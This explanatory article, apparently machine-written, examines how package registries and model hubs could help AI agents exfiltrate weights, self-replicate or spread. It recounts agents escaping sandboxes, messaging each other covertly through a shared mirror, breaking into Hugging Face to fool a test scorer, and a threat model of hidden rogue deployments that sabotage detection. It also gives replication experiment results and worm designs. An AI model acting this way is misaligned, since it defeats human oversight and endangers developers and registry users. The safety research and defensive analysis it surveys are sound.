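# Model Hubs and Package Registries as Channels for AI Self-Exfiltration and Spread

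## What model hubs and package registries are, and how they run other people's code

A package registry is a public service that programmers use to install software other people wrote. The Python Package Index, or PyPI, serves Python, and npm serves JavaScript. A model hub hosts trained AI models, datasets and small applications, and the best known is Hugging Face. The word "repository" covers both. Almost anyone can publish files on them, and other people's computers download those files and often run them.

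AI safety researchers are interested in repositories because AI agents can use them too. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can act on computers over many steps. Programmers already have agents install packages and download models. An agent acting against its developer's wishes might use the same services to copy itself elsewhere, plant code in other people's software or spread from machine to machine. Whether it could succeed depends a good deal on details such as how large a file the service accepts and exactly when a stranger's code starts to run.

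The main repositories are very large. PyPI's home page lists 928,990 projects, more than 22 million files and 1,135,222 users. npm says that it has more than two million packages, that more than 17 million developers rely on it, and that it is the largest software registry in the world. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists over three million models, one million datasets and two million applications. These totals count different things and include many items that hardly anyone downloads.

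### From publication to installation

A programmer who wants to share a small library for formatting dates first creates an account on a package registry. According to Packt's textbook chapter *The Python Package Index*, PyPI lets anybody register and distribute projects for free. npm also lets account holders share code with any other user. No editor reads the package before it goes up.

To show that an upload comes from the account holder, a program sends the registry an access token, a secret string used in place of a password. npm lets the owner limit a token to particular packages, to reading or publishing, and to a set period. The registry checks the token but cannot directly check who is using it, so a thief or an AI agent with a valid token looks much like the account holder.

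Some npm tokens also skip two-factor authentication, the second check a person normally completes at login. GitHub, which runs npm, is phasing out the most sensitive uses of these tokens. Under its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), they will lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027. A program holding one will then be able to submit a package, but a human will have to approve it before it becomes public. Projects that want fully automatic releases can switch to trusted publishing, in which the registry recognises the project's build system and nobody has to store a long-lived token.

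With the token in place, the programmer uploads a release, which consists of the software and its metadata. The metadata includes a name, a version number and a list of dependencies, which are the other packages the library needs.

To install a package, a user types one command. An installer program finds the package, reads its list of dependencies and downloads those too, then their dependencies, and so on. The command can bring in code from dozens of publishers whose names the user has never seen.

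The publisher's code may first run when the user's own program calls the library, or earlier, during installation. An npm package can include install scripts, small programs meant for chores such as compiling a component for the user's machine. For years npm ran these scripts automatically, including those of packages deep in the dependency list. GitHub called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026).

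That changed with npm version 12 in July 2026. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the user's project explicitly allows them. The list of approved packages is kept with the project's files. The new version also no longer fetches dependencies from Git or arbitrary web addresses unless the user permits it. Python's installer, pip, can also run a package's own build code during installation when it installs from source code instead of a ready-built file.

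GitHub explains that attackers favoured install scripts because they could steal credentials immediately, without waiting for someone to use the package. With scripts off, malicious code runs only when the package is used, but that may be soon after installation, since people mostly install packages to use them. Machines with older versions of npm still run install scripts by default. The code usually has the same permissions as the person or program that started it, and on a developer's computer these often include access to tokens for other services.

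New versions reach users the same way the first one did. Many projects use automated tools to propose updates, and a bad release can reach them before anyone notices a problem. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has therefore waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes.

### What comes with a downloaded model

A model on Hugging Face is stored in a version-controlled folder that can hold any kind of file. The largest files contain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A much smaller configuration file describes the network's structure, such as its number of layers. To load the model, a program reads the configuration, builds a network with that structure and fills in the weights. If the design is unusual, the publisher may add Python files that define it. The standard loading library runs these files only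 if the user opts in.

Like those Python files, model weights can contain code if they are saved in pickle, an older format that Python programs use to save almost any object to disk. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies pickle as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some of those instructions can tell Python to call a function, and the format doesn't restrict them to harmless functions. Python follows the instructions when it loads the file, so a user who only wanted to open a set of numbers may run a stranger's program.

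PyTorch has refused most such calls by default since version 2.6, released in early 2025. Older versions and other tools remain in use, though, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still describes pickle as "a pervasive security issue" for both the companies that host models and the people who download them. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code in a weights file "is not always malicious", which makes uploads harder to scan for threats.

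The safetensors format avoids this problem because its files contain no instructions for a loader to follow. Each file has a short header listing the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. Three AI organisations, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, arranged an outside security audit of the format. The auditors found some imprecise wording in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The format also loads faster, which gave people a reason to switch even if they didn't care about security.

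Safetensors protects only the weights file, so a folder with safetensors weights can still include Python files. A model that loads safely may still behave badly once it is running, particularly if it drives an agent with access to tools.

Hugging Face also runs publishers' code on its own machines. Its Spaces feature hosts small web applications, and users can run these on graphics processors, the chips that large models need. A package registry, by contrast, mainly stores and distributes files.

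### Package mirrors and sandboxed agents

Many organisations do not want every machine on their network to contact PyPI or npm directly, so they use a package mirror, a private server that fetches packages from the public registries and stores them for the organisation's machines. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* lists ordinary reasons to do this, including faster installation, offline work, corporate firewalls and "plain Internet flakiness".

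Some mirrors are full clones, which regularly copy everything new from the public registry, whether or not anyone has asked for it, as PyPI Stats describes. Others are caching proxies, which fetch a package only on request. JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases* describes how this works in Artifactory, a widely used commercial product. When a developer requests a package, Artifactory downloads it from the public registry and keeps a copy for the next developer who requests it. The difference matters for security because a request to a caching proxy can cause a machine with internet access to connect to the outside, whereas a clone serves packages it already holds.

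The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss research centre, runs a proxy of this kind. Staff can reach it from every PSI network, including those without internet access, according to PSI's instruction page *Python*. Packages that the proxy has already fetched stay available even if they disappear from the internet. This helps scientists repeat old analyses, but it also means that a malicious package could survive in a private cache after the public registry had deleted it.

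AI developers have a similar need. They often run agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents' actions can affect, and for some tasks they cut off internet access. But an agent that writes software will soon need a library that the sandbox lacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company gave sandboxed models access to a self-hosted copy of Artifactory. The agents could then install packages but, in theory, could not browse the web.

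Commercial coding agents show the same compromise, with differences in how far each company opens the door:

- Anthropic starts new cloud environments for its coding agent, Claude Code, with limited network access but with package registries allowed, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*.
- GitHub places a firewall around its Copilot coding agent and by default lets the agent through to the registries of a dozen programming languages. The company warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.
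- OpenAI switches internet access off by default once its Codex agent takes over from the setup scripts. Users can turn it on for a preset list of sites. The list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes PyPI and npm but not Hugging Face.

A mirror can narrow these permissions. When an organisation sets up a Python mirror in Anthropic's Claude Science product, PyPI's own addresses come off the list of sites the sandbox may contact, though Anthropic's *Network requirements* specifies that npm and GitHub stay on it.

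A sandbox with a mirror is still connected to the outside. Files come in from the public internet, and the agent's requests go to a server that many other machines share. Such servers restrict what users can do. For example, people can delete files from an Artifactory cache but cannot add new ones, according to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*. In the months before July 2026, OpenAI's agents nonetheless found ways to write files into Artifactory and to reach the internet through it.

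### Self-exfiltration, self-replication and supply chain attacks

Discussions of this subject often run three different events together.

Self-exfiltration is an AI copying its own weights out of its developer's control. It counts even if the copy is stored on a server that can't run it, because anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model later.

Self-replication is an AI setting up a working copy of itself on another machine. An agent that runs on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can do this by downloading a public copy and starting it. This isn't exfiltration, because the developer gave up control of those weights when it released them.

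A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or data that they already trust and install. People have carried out such attacks for many years without AI. An AI agent could also carry one out, for example by publishing a malicious package, without moving its own weights.

Security engineers use "self-replication" to describe malware as well as AI models. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) uses the term for a package worm, malicious code that uses stolen publishing rights to add itself to other packages. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages to stop that worm, which copied its own code and not an AI model. An AI could in principle write or release a worm, and a worm could in principle help an AI find machines to run on, but evidence that worms spread well doesn't show that AI models do.

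### Five parts a repository could play

An agent might use a repository as a place to send weights. Hugging Face is built for files of this size. Its storage system splits large files into chunks to speed up transfers, and one of its services is meant for files such as training checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. PyPI is a poor fit because its default limits, given in *Storage Limits*, are 100 MB per file and 10 GB per project, and publishers who want more must write to the staff and explain why. A small model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB, which exceeds the project limit. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 2 TB at the same precision, nearly a twentieth of the 43.6 TB that PyPI gives as the combined size of all its projects. Even if a hub accepted the files, the company that runs it could delete them from its servers.

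An agent can also use a repository to download weights, which is the ordinary purpose of a model hub and requires no break-in. This helps the agent replicate only if its own model is public. An agent that runs on a closed model could download a different model from Hugging Face and put it to work, but that model would not be a copy of the agent.

A repository delivers a publisher's code to everyone who installs the package or loads the model. An AI agent could publish harmful code this way. It could also install a harmful package while doing its job, which is a real possibility now that coding agents' lists of permitted sites include registries.

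Repositories can also be used to leave messages or data. Anyone with write access to a package can put text in its name, description or files, and others can read it without running any code. The reader could be another agent or a later run of the same one. A short note fits within size limits that would prevent someone from storing model weights.

These four uses require different permissions. Fetching a model or installing a package requires only read access, which for public files means no account is needed. Uploading weights or publishing a package normally requires a token with write access. OpenAI offers Codex users a setting that limits the agent to the types of web request meant for reading. Such a rule mainly restricts what an agent can send out, so the agent can still download a malicious package.

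Finally, a repository can be a target. It holds user accounts, access tokens and private files, and its servers often have to process files uploaded by strangers. An intruder who takes over popular accounts, or the service itself, can reach people who merely install something they have used for years. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems with the narrower aim of finding solutions to a cybersecurity test.

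## The main views on whether repositories could help an AI escape or spread

Some people expect AI models to start copying themselves between machines, and think that freely downloadable models make this easier. Others worry more about copies that never leave the developer's own computers. Many security engineers see the incidents of 2026 as routine security failures that companies already know how to fix. Hugging Face says that people defending computers need open models as much as attackers do.

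A person can hold several of these views at once, and some do. In practice they disagree mostly about what to fix first.

### Self-replication is near, and open models lower its cost

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave this worry its current form in 2024 with its rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such agents find their own computers and keep themselves running, so police have no owner to arrest, as they would if a criminal gang were running a stolen model.

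People disagree about whether such agents could become numerous. The more work they do, the easier they are to notice, and they would compete with companies that own far more computer chips. A small group that stayed quiet might last longer but do less harm.

Air and colleagues work with Palisade Research, which tests new models for their hacking ability. They got publicly available models to break into deliberately vulnerable servers and launch working copies there, and concluded that "autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical". They see two ways self-replication could happen outside a laboratory.

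In one scenario, a person releases a self-copying agent on purpose. Self-spreading malware is already common, and both states and criminals would benefit from a version that can find weaknesses nobody programmed it to look for. It would also be cheap to run. The smaller models in Palisade's experiments need only one data-centre graphics processor, which rents for one or two dollars an hour, and the software that turned those models into agents is free.

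In the other, an agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues are more tentative about this case. They note that the UK government's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They write that current systems "may not yet possess persistent motivations to self-replicate".

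They expect this to change because companies are training models to pursue longer and longer tasks. An agent with a long task does better if it stays running, controls more resources and is hard to shut down. Theorists have made this argument since at least 2008. This is a reason to expect self-preservation, but a model could also learn to finish long tasks without learning to preserve itself after they are done.

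An agent that runs on a closed model must also get its own weights out of the company or recreate them, and then find hardware powerful enough to run them. Air and colleagues suggest that it might settle for a smaller, cheaper model instead. If the agent only needs a task done, a model from a hub may be good enough, since the agent could give it the task in writing.

Hubs played a minor part in Palisade's experiments. The agents usually copied the weights from the machine they were already on, though some downloaded them from Hugging Face without being prompted to. Using a hub also makes detection harder, because large model downloads are routine at any company that works with AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

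In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers have until now had to choose between two methods. A skilled team can tailor an attack to one target, which is slow and expensive. A traditional worm spreads almost for free, but it exploits a fixed set of flaws, so people can stop it by patching them. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine. The model runs on computers the worm has already taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

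No AI company can shut such a worm down either. A company can refuse harmful requests or close a customer's account only if the model runs on its service. Guan and colleagues call these controls "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that carries its own model. Defenders also have no central machine to switch off.

Both groups tested their agents under easy conditions. Every machine on the network that Guan and colleagues built had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Palisade told its agents which server to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips is "likely the primary bottleneck" in the real world.

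The argument also concerns open-weight models more than the services that host them. Neither group relied on a package registry to spread its agents. If Hugging Face deleted a dangerous model, everyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy, as would any worm carrying it. The experiments, if persuasive, are therefore a stronger reason for caution before a model's release than for policing the hub afterwards.

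### The greater danger may stay inside the developer

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is one of three people who investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. She thinks the most dangerous AI agents may not need to escape, and she worries most about a rogue deployment inside an AI company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission".

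She explained why in a long interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. An AI company has the newest models and an enormous supply of computing power, and an agent with an employee's credentials could use both. An agent that escaped would have to scrape together computers in what she calls "the hardscrabble world of the outside", while the company it had left went on building better models. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

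1. Agents have a reason to want unsupervised helpers. In July each agent had one task and a fixed budget, and the agents spent a good deal of effort managing those budgets. Helpers without such limits would have been useful for almost everything they were trying to do. Cotra thinks they would probably have started some if they had found an easy way.
2. Some agents get enough access to start others, with monitoring switched off. Cotra imagines a group of between 100 and 10,000, using a share of the company's computing power too small for anyone to miss.
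3. The group recruits new models as the company produces them. It could send them instructions or, with deeper access, tamper with their training data.
4. The group interferes with the tools people would use to find it. AI agents already do much of the work of reading logs, and they make so many honest mistakes that sabotage could pass for sloppiness.
5. The company hands over more and more of its research to AI, while governments and armies come to depend on its models. By then the hidden group may control the company's work and have a path to controlling much else.

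Cotra thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment within six months, unless security improves dramatically. Her forecast covers only such a deployment, not an AI takeover of the world, so it doesn't depend on robot armies and the like being ready by then. The later steps could take much longer, and she accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice.

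Another objection is that companies should run dangerous tests on computers with no outside connection. That would probably have kept the July agents away from Hugging Face, but it does less to prevent what Cotra describes. Agents that do a company's research need access to its code, data and computing clusters, the same resources a hidden group would use.

Another possible reading of the July events is that the agents were just trying very hard to pass a test, and that "rogue" is too strong a word. Cotra concedes part of this, since the agents hardly thought about humans and did little to hide from them. When later agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters, their activity was so conspicuous that the security team quickly shut them down.

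She attributes this to circumstance. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check their work, so they worked hard to fool it. She thinks they would have tried just as hard to fool people if they had read that people would check it. That is plausible, since the same models can hold sophisticated conversations about human relationships. But researchers can't easily test it, because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved and says nobody may evaluate it.

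Before July, METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to find and remove them. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

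The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without anyone announcing it. They could also remove private information from the report. METR says the removed material was not important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

On this view, the weights an agent might upload to a hub matter less than the services that connect agents inside a company, such as package mirrors. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they used a shared mirror to post messages to each other.

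A public hub could still help a hidden group of agents inside a company even if the company's weights never left it. Cotra suggests that the agents might set up open-weight models elsewhere, with instructions to assist the group inside. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, worries more about agents spreading outside companies. He thinks agents that broke into Hugging Face could probably reach some of the internet's poorly secured computers, and that removing them might then be like trying to clear Florida of mosquitoes. Cotra agrees that this could happen, but she concentrates on rogue deployments inside companies because she thinks they are the most likely to grow into a takeover.

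### The incidents look like ordinary security failures

Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the July intrusion as the first real case of AI escaping human control. Many security engineers described the same events less dramatically. Dominic White of the security company Orange Cyberdefense said that the agents got through because of embarrassingly basic flaws, not AI brilliance (van Rooyen, 2026, *'Really embarrassing'*).

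Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, asked who had designed the sandbox. He told The Stack that it was "entirely unnecessary" to give the agents access to a caching proxy, which connects to the internet. For a hacking test, the organisers could in principle list the necessary packages beforehand and put them in the sandbox.

The techniques were not new either. Security researchers who had studied Hugging Face's timeline of the attack told TechCrunch that any capable human red team, a group hired to attack a system as a test, would have used them. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* repeats their assessment and describes the attack as loud and "entirely stoppable". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies "the speed and autonomy of the operator" as the new element. It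 recommends isolating anything that runs code and keeping track of the passwords and machine accounts that let an intruder go further, which would have made sense ten years ago.

Some of these writers object to blaming the AI at all. A contributor to WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, called the incident "a human failing to control the AI agents involved". The blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blames OpenAI for weak protections and Hugging Face for a vulnerable production database.

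This view appeals because it gives people practical steps they can take now. Someone who runs a server can isolate it and replace its passwords without first deciding whether AI agents have goals. Such measures also work against human attackers. The new npm default on install scripts, for example, hinders anyone publishing a malicious package, human or AI.

But a known remedy helps only if people apply it properly. OpenAI strengthened its test security after July, yet its agents escaped from a sandbox again in September. The company then stopped training for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). A security engineer could fairly reply that OpenAI did the job badly both times. But OpenAI had strong reasons to get it right the second time and plenty of money to spend on it, so the remedies may be harder to apply than they sound.

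Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for whatever holes remain. The July test's creators estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of its problems were impossible to solve as intended, and OpenAI had trained its agents to persist with tasks that looked impossible. Cotra instead wants companies to remove agents' reason to look for holes by no longer training them on tasks that reward cheating. Punishing agents only when they are caught may teach them to avoid being caught.

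Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, also emphasises behaviour. He said in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that the models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" and did it anyway.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A badly configured sandbox explains how the agents got out, while their training may explain why they tried. An engineer can repair the sandbox without knowing why they tried. But the agents' motives do affect how secure the sandbox must be, because one that contains a single curious agent may not contain a thousand that share what they learn.

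### Open models help defenders too

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face complained about the safeguards on commercial AI models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, which meant giving a model large numbers of real attack commands. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead.

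Hugging Face concludes that, before an emergency, organisations should choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves. A provider's safeguards then can't lock them out, and stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence stay on their own systems. The company says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, goes somewhat further and thinks the episode made "the strongest case yet" that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with their guardrails off because OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, but the people cleaning up afterwards had to use models with the guardrails on.

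Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its experience is a fair example of the problem. AI companies could solve part of it by giving vetted security teams accounts with fewer restrictions. That would take preparation, and the teams would still have to send the evidence to an outside company.

Hugging Face's investigators and Guan and colleagues' worm both used models running on machines where no AI company could refuse a request. This helped the investigators, but it also makes the worm hard to stop. A release policy can't easily give defenders this advantage without also giving it to attackers. Air and colleagues add that anyone can remove an open model's safety training by training it further.

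Cotra is worried about AI in general but fairly relaxed about open models, which she called "overall much less scary" on the Dwarkesh Podcast. She accepts that they will later be able to do many of the frightening things that the most advanced models do now, but argues that by then the most advanced models will be doing something worse, from a much better position.

Cotra also values open models for research. Outside scientists can examine an open model in detail, but they have no access to the one that took part in the July intrusion. She can imagine the United States and China jointly training an open model that both trust and sending it to inspect each other's AI projects. Patel hoped that open models might help keep the leading companies' systems in check, but Cotra doubts it because she expects open models to be too far behind.

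All these benefits come from being able to download a model. They don't require a hub to accept executable code from strangers, or users to run that code when they load the files. A hub could keep offering open weights while discouraging file formats that can hide a program. This would help against malicious uploads, but not against a worm that uses an ordinary open-weight model.

### How company policies have treated replication

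AI companies used to give self-replication a more prominent place in their safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models gain dangerous abilities. At first, autonomous replication was one of the abilities that would trigger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

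OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when version 2 of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from the tracked categories, which can delay a model's release, to a research category, which can't. This history comes from Air and colleagues and describes the position in May 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules while their models were becoming much better at Palisade's replication task, which looks like poor timing to someone who thinks self-replication is near. Replication is also hard to undo, since each copy has to be found separately. This is a reason for a threshold that takes effect before a model can replicate reliably, but under the newer rules a model could become very good at replication without triggering anything.

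A security engineer might find the change sensible. Copying files to a server and starting a program is routine work for system administrators. It becomes dangerous when the agent has broken into the server or stolen the password, and a company can test for those abilities and guard against them directly. On this view, a separate threshold for replication adds little if the rules on hacking and on protecting the weights are strong, though that is a big assumption after the escapes of 2026.

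Cotra's argument suggests a different gap. Agents could start a rogue deployment on their developer's own computers just by using the company's normal way of launching a model, so a rule about copying weights to the outside world might never apply.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement depends on four factual questions. The first is whether the weights of the best models can be moved out of the companies that hold them. If those models are too large or too closely guarded to move, agents that spread across the internet will have to use open-weight models, and Cotra has good reason to concentrate on the companies. If closed weights are easy to move, a rogue deployment could start inside a company and continue outside it, and finding the original copies would no longer be enough to stop it.

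People also disagree about whether agents will plant harmful code in public software without being asked, though there is less doubt that they can. Patel cites a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos model was willing to carry out supply chain attacks. Security engineers would ask what the model had been told and why it could reach anything real during the test, while Cotra would ask what in its training had made the attack seem worthwhile. If an agent did this during ordinary work, without having been given a hacking task, the behavior would be harder to attribute to a badly designed test.

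Planted code then has to spread. An AI could use an existing method, since worms written by people have already spread through npm by stealing publishing rights. Guan and colleagues add the possibility of a worm that changes its approach when the old one stops working. This would be a serious change if existing worms mostly stop because defenders close one particular gap. But an adaptive worm might do little better than existing ones if those stop because registries delete the packages and cancel the stolen tokens.

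Quick removal and better account security at registries would support the engineers' confidence in known remedies, at least for malicious packages. But removing a package doesn't delete copies already in private mirrors or on users' machines. Registries and hubs could also do little about a rogue deployment inside an AI company, since the AI might never publish anything.

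## Can an AI copy its own weights, and what would a model hub add?

Some AI models can already break into a weakly protected server, copy their own weights onto it and start a working copy there. In published experiments, only open-weight models have done this. Closed models have completed the same steps with another model's weights, one of them far more reliably.

Researchers distinguish capability, whether a model can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it would try. They can measure capability by telling a model to copy itself and counting how often it succeeds. Propensity is harder to measure, because they have to set up a situation in which copying would be useful to the model and then see whether it copies itself without being told to. Propensity matters less when a person is behind the attack, since anyone who wants to release a self-copying agent can tell an open-weight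 model to copy itself.

### Early tests of the separate skills

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, setting up a model on other computers and remaining on them. In a summary of earlier research, Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The scoring was generous because a model needed to succeed only once in ten attempts at a task.

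RepliBench did not require a model to do all four jobs in a row. A model can do well on each job and still fail at the full sequence most of the time. If it completes each job 80% of the time, and success on each is independent of the others, it will complete all four only about 41% of the time.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the copying from start to finish. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replicated itself in 70% of attempts. The researchers had given it direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

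### Breaking in and copying

Palisade's 2026 experiments also required the agent to break into the target system before copying the model to it. Most runs used two containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers. One ran the agent and held the weights. The other ran a small web application with a security flaw that Palisade had put there. Air and colleagues gave the agent the target's address and told it to take control of the target and set up a working copy of the model, but it had to find the flaw itself.

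The four applications Palisade built as targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single flaw of a kind common in real software, and none had a firewall, intrusion detection or a limit on repeated requests. Each also held the login details for its server, which real web applications rarely do, so a real intruder would usually need further steps to get from the website to the server.

Palisade tracked eight milestones and counted a run as a success only if the agent reached the last one. To break in, the agent had to find the application, obtain the login details, log in to the server and confirm that it had full administrator control. To make the copy, it had to find the model files, transfer them, start the program that runs the model and, finally, get an answer from the new copy.

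The table shows the results for the first of the four targets. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
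| GPT-5.4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |

Counting refusals as failures lowers some models' success rates considerably. Qwen3.5-122B falls from 19% to 7% and GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%, while Opus 4.6 falls only to 72%. The lower figures better reflect what happens when someone asks once. The higher figures are more useful for judging a determined attacker, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and their answer depended on how Palisade worded the request.

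Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 16% of them. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 runs but never got a copy to work. Air and colleagues attribute most of the open-weight models' later failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once.

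Newer models handled these problems better. Success rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be luck. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes their overall hacking ability as the strongest of any models it had released. The best current models would probably do better than 81% on such easy targets.

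Moving the weights was also easier than getting them to run. Qwen3.6-27B transferred its weights in 27 of the 48 runs it didn't refuse, but only 16 ended with a working copy. Self-exfiltration requires only the transfer, so a test that counts working copies would understate how often a closed model could get its weights out if it had access to them.

Palisade's experiments don't show that a closed model can copy its own weights. Claude and GPT ran on their developers' or cloud providers' computers and sent commands to Palisade's test machines, which held Qwen's weights. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install a model on a server it has hacked. That skill is useful for replication, but Opus had no way to reach its own weights, which it would need to copy itself.

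### Copies that make further copies

Spreading also requires each new copy to replicate itself. To test this, Palisade saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B exactly as the agents had left them and had them attack new servers with different flaws. Copies at the second stage succeeded in 9% of runs, and copies at the third stage succeeded in 6% of the runs they didn't refuse.

In a separate demonstration, Palisade rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and then left it alone. The agent broke into the second machine, copied over its weights, software and original prompt, and started the new copy, which did the same to the third machine. The copy on the third machine then copied itself to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade stopped it there, while the last copy was still able to attack.

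The researchers had set up each machine so that the same name always pointed to the next target. The agents therefore never had to search for a victim or find one with a suitable graphics processor. The demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but not how likely one is to succeed.

A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one further copy on average, so growth depends on how many vulnerable servers each copy can find. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy that attempts four targets similar to those in Palisade's tests will produce about 1.3 new copies, and the population will grow. If it finds only two such targets before someone shuts it down, it will produce about 0.7, and the population will shrink. Servers with weak security and large graphics processors are much rarer in the real world than in Palisade's tests, so an agent might struggle to find even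 two.

### A worm that shares its model

Guan and colleagues tested spread on a larger scale. Their network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all cut off from the internet. They released one agent, let it run for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. Some runs reached a seventh generation of copies. Only 44% of attempts to break into a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others could try the same target. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm. It had to query its model hundreds of times for each target.

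Each of these 20.4 copies included the agent's software, but not all included the model's weights. Most of the 33 machines couldn't run the model, because only five counted as having graphics processors. The worm's design lets a copy on a machine without one send its queries to a model running on another infected machine.

Guan and colleagues had too few processors to give every simulated network its own, so in the main runs all copies of the worm used a model running on a shared pool of hardware. Those runs didn't test whether the worm could set up the model on a machine it had seized. The researchers tested this separately on machines with real graphics processors, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

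The worm's underlying model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, and it kept making mistakes when it tried to install its own software. The researchers therefore wrote special tools for packaging and launching copies. With these tools, the worm copied itself onto 88% of the machines it had broken into. Palisade used general-purpose coding tools, so its lower success rates may better indicate what an agent could do without such preparation.

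Guan and colleagues' design also reduces the number of powerful machines a worm needs. Palisade's agents needed a suitable graphics processor for every copy, but a worm that shares its model can use a few powerful machines to direct many weak ones, such as ordinary office computers. Defenders therefore have a reason to protect the powerful machines first, although the worm can switch to another if it loses one.

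A copied agent needs ordinary software libraries to run, and a new machine may not have them. Guan and colleagues supplied these from a local store that imitated internet access. Outside the laboratory, they would normally come from a package registry or mirror. An agent would download them as any programmer does, without publishing anything malicious, so a scan of uploaded packages wouldn't catch it.

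### What has prompted models to copy themselves

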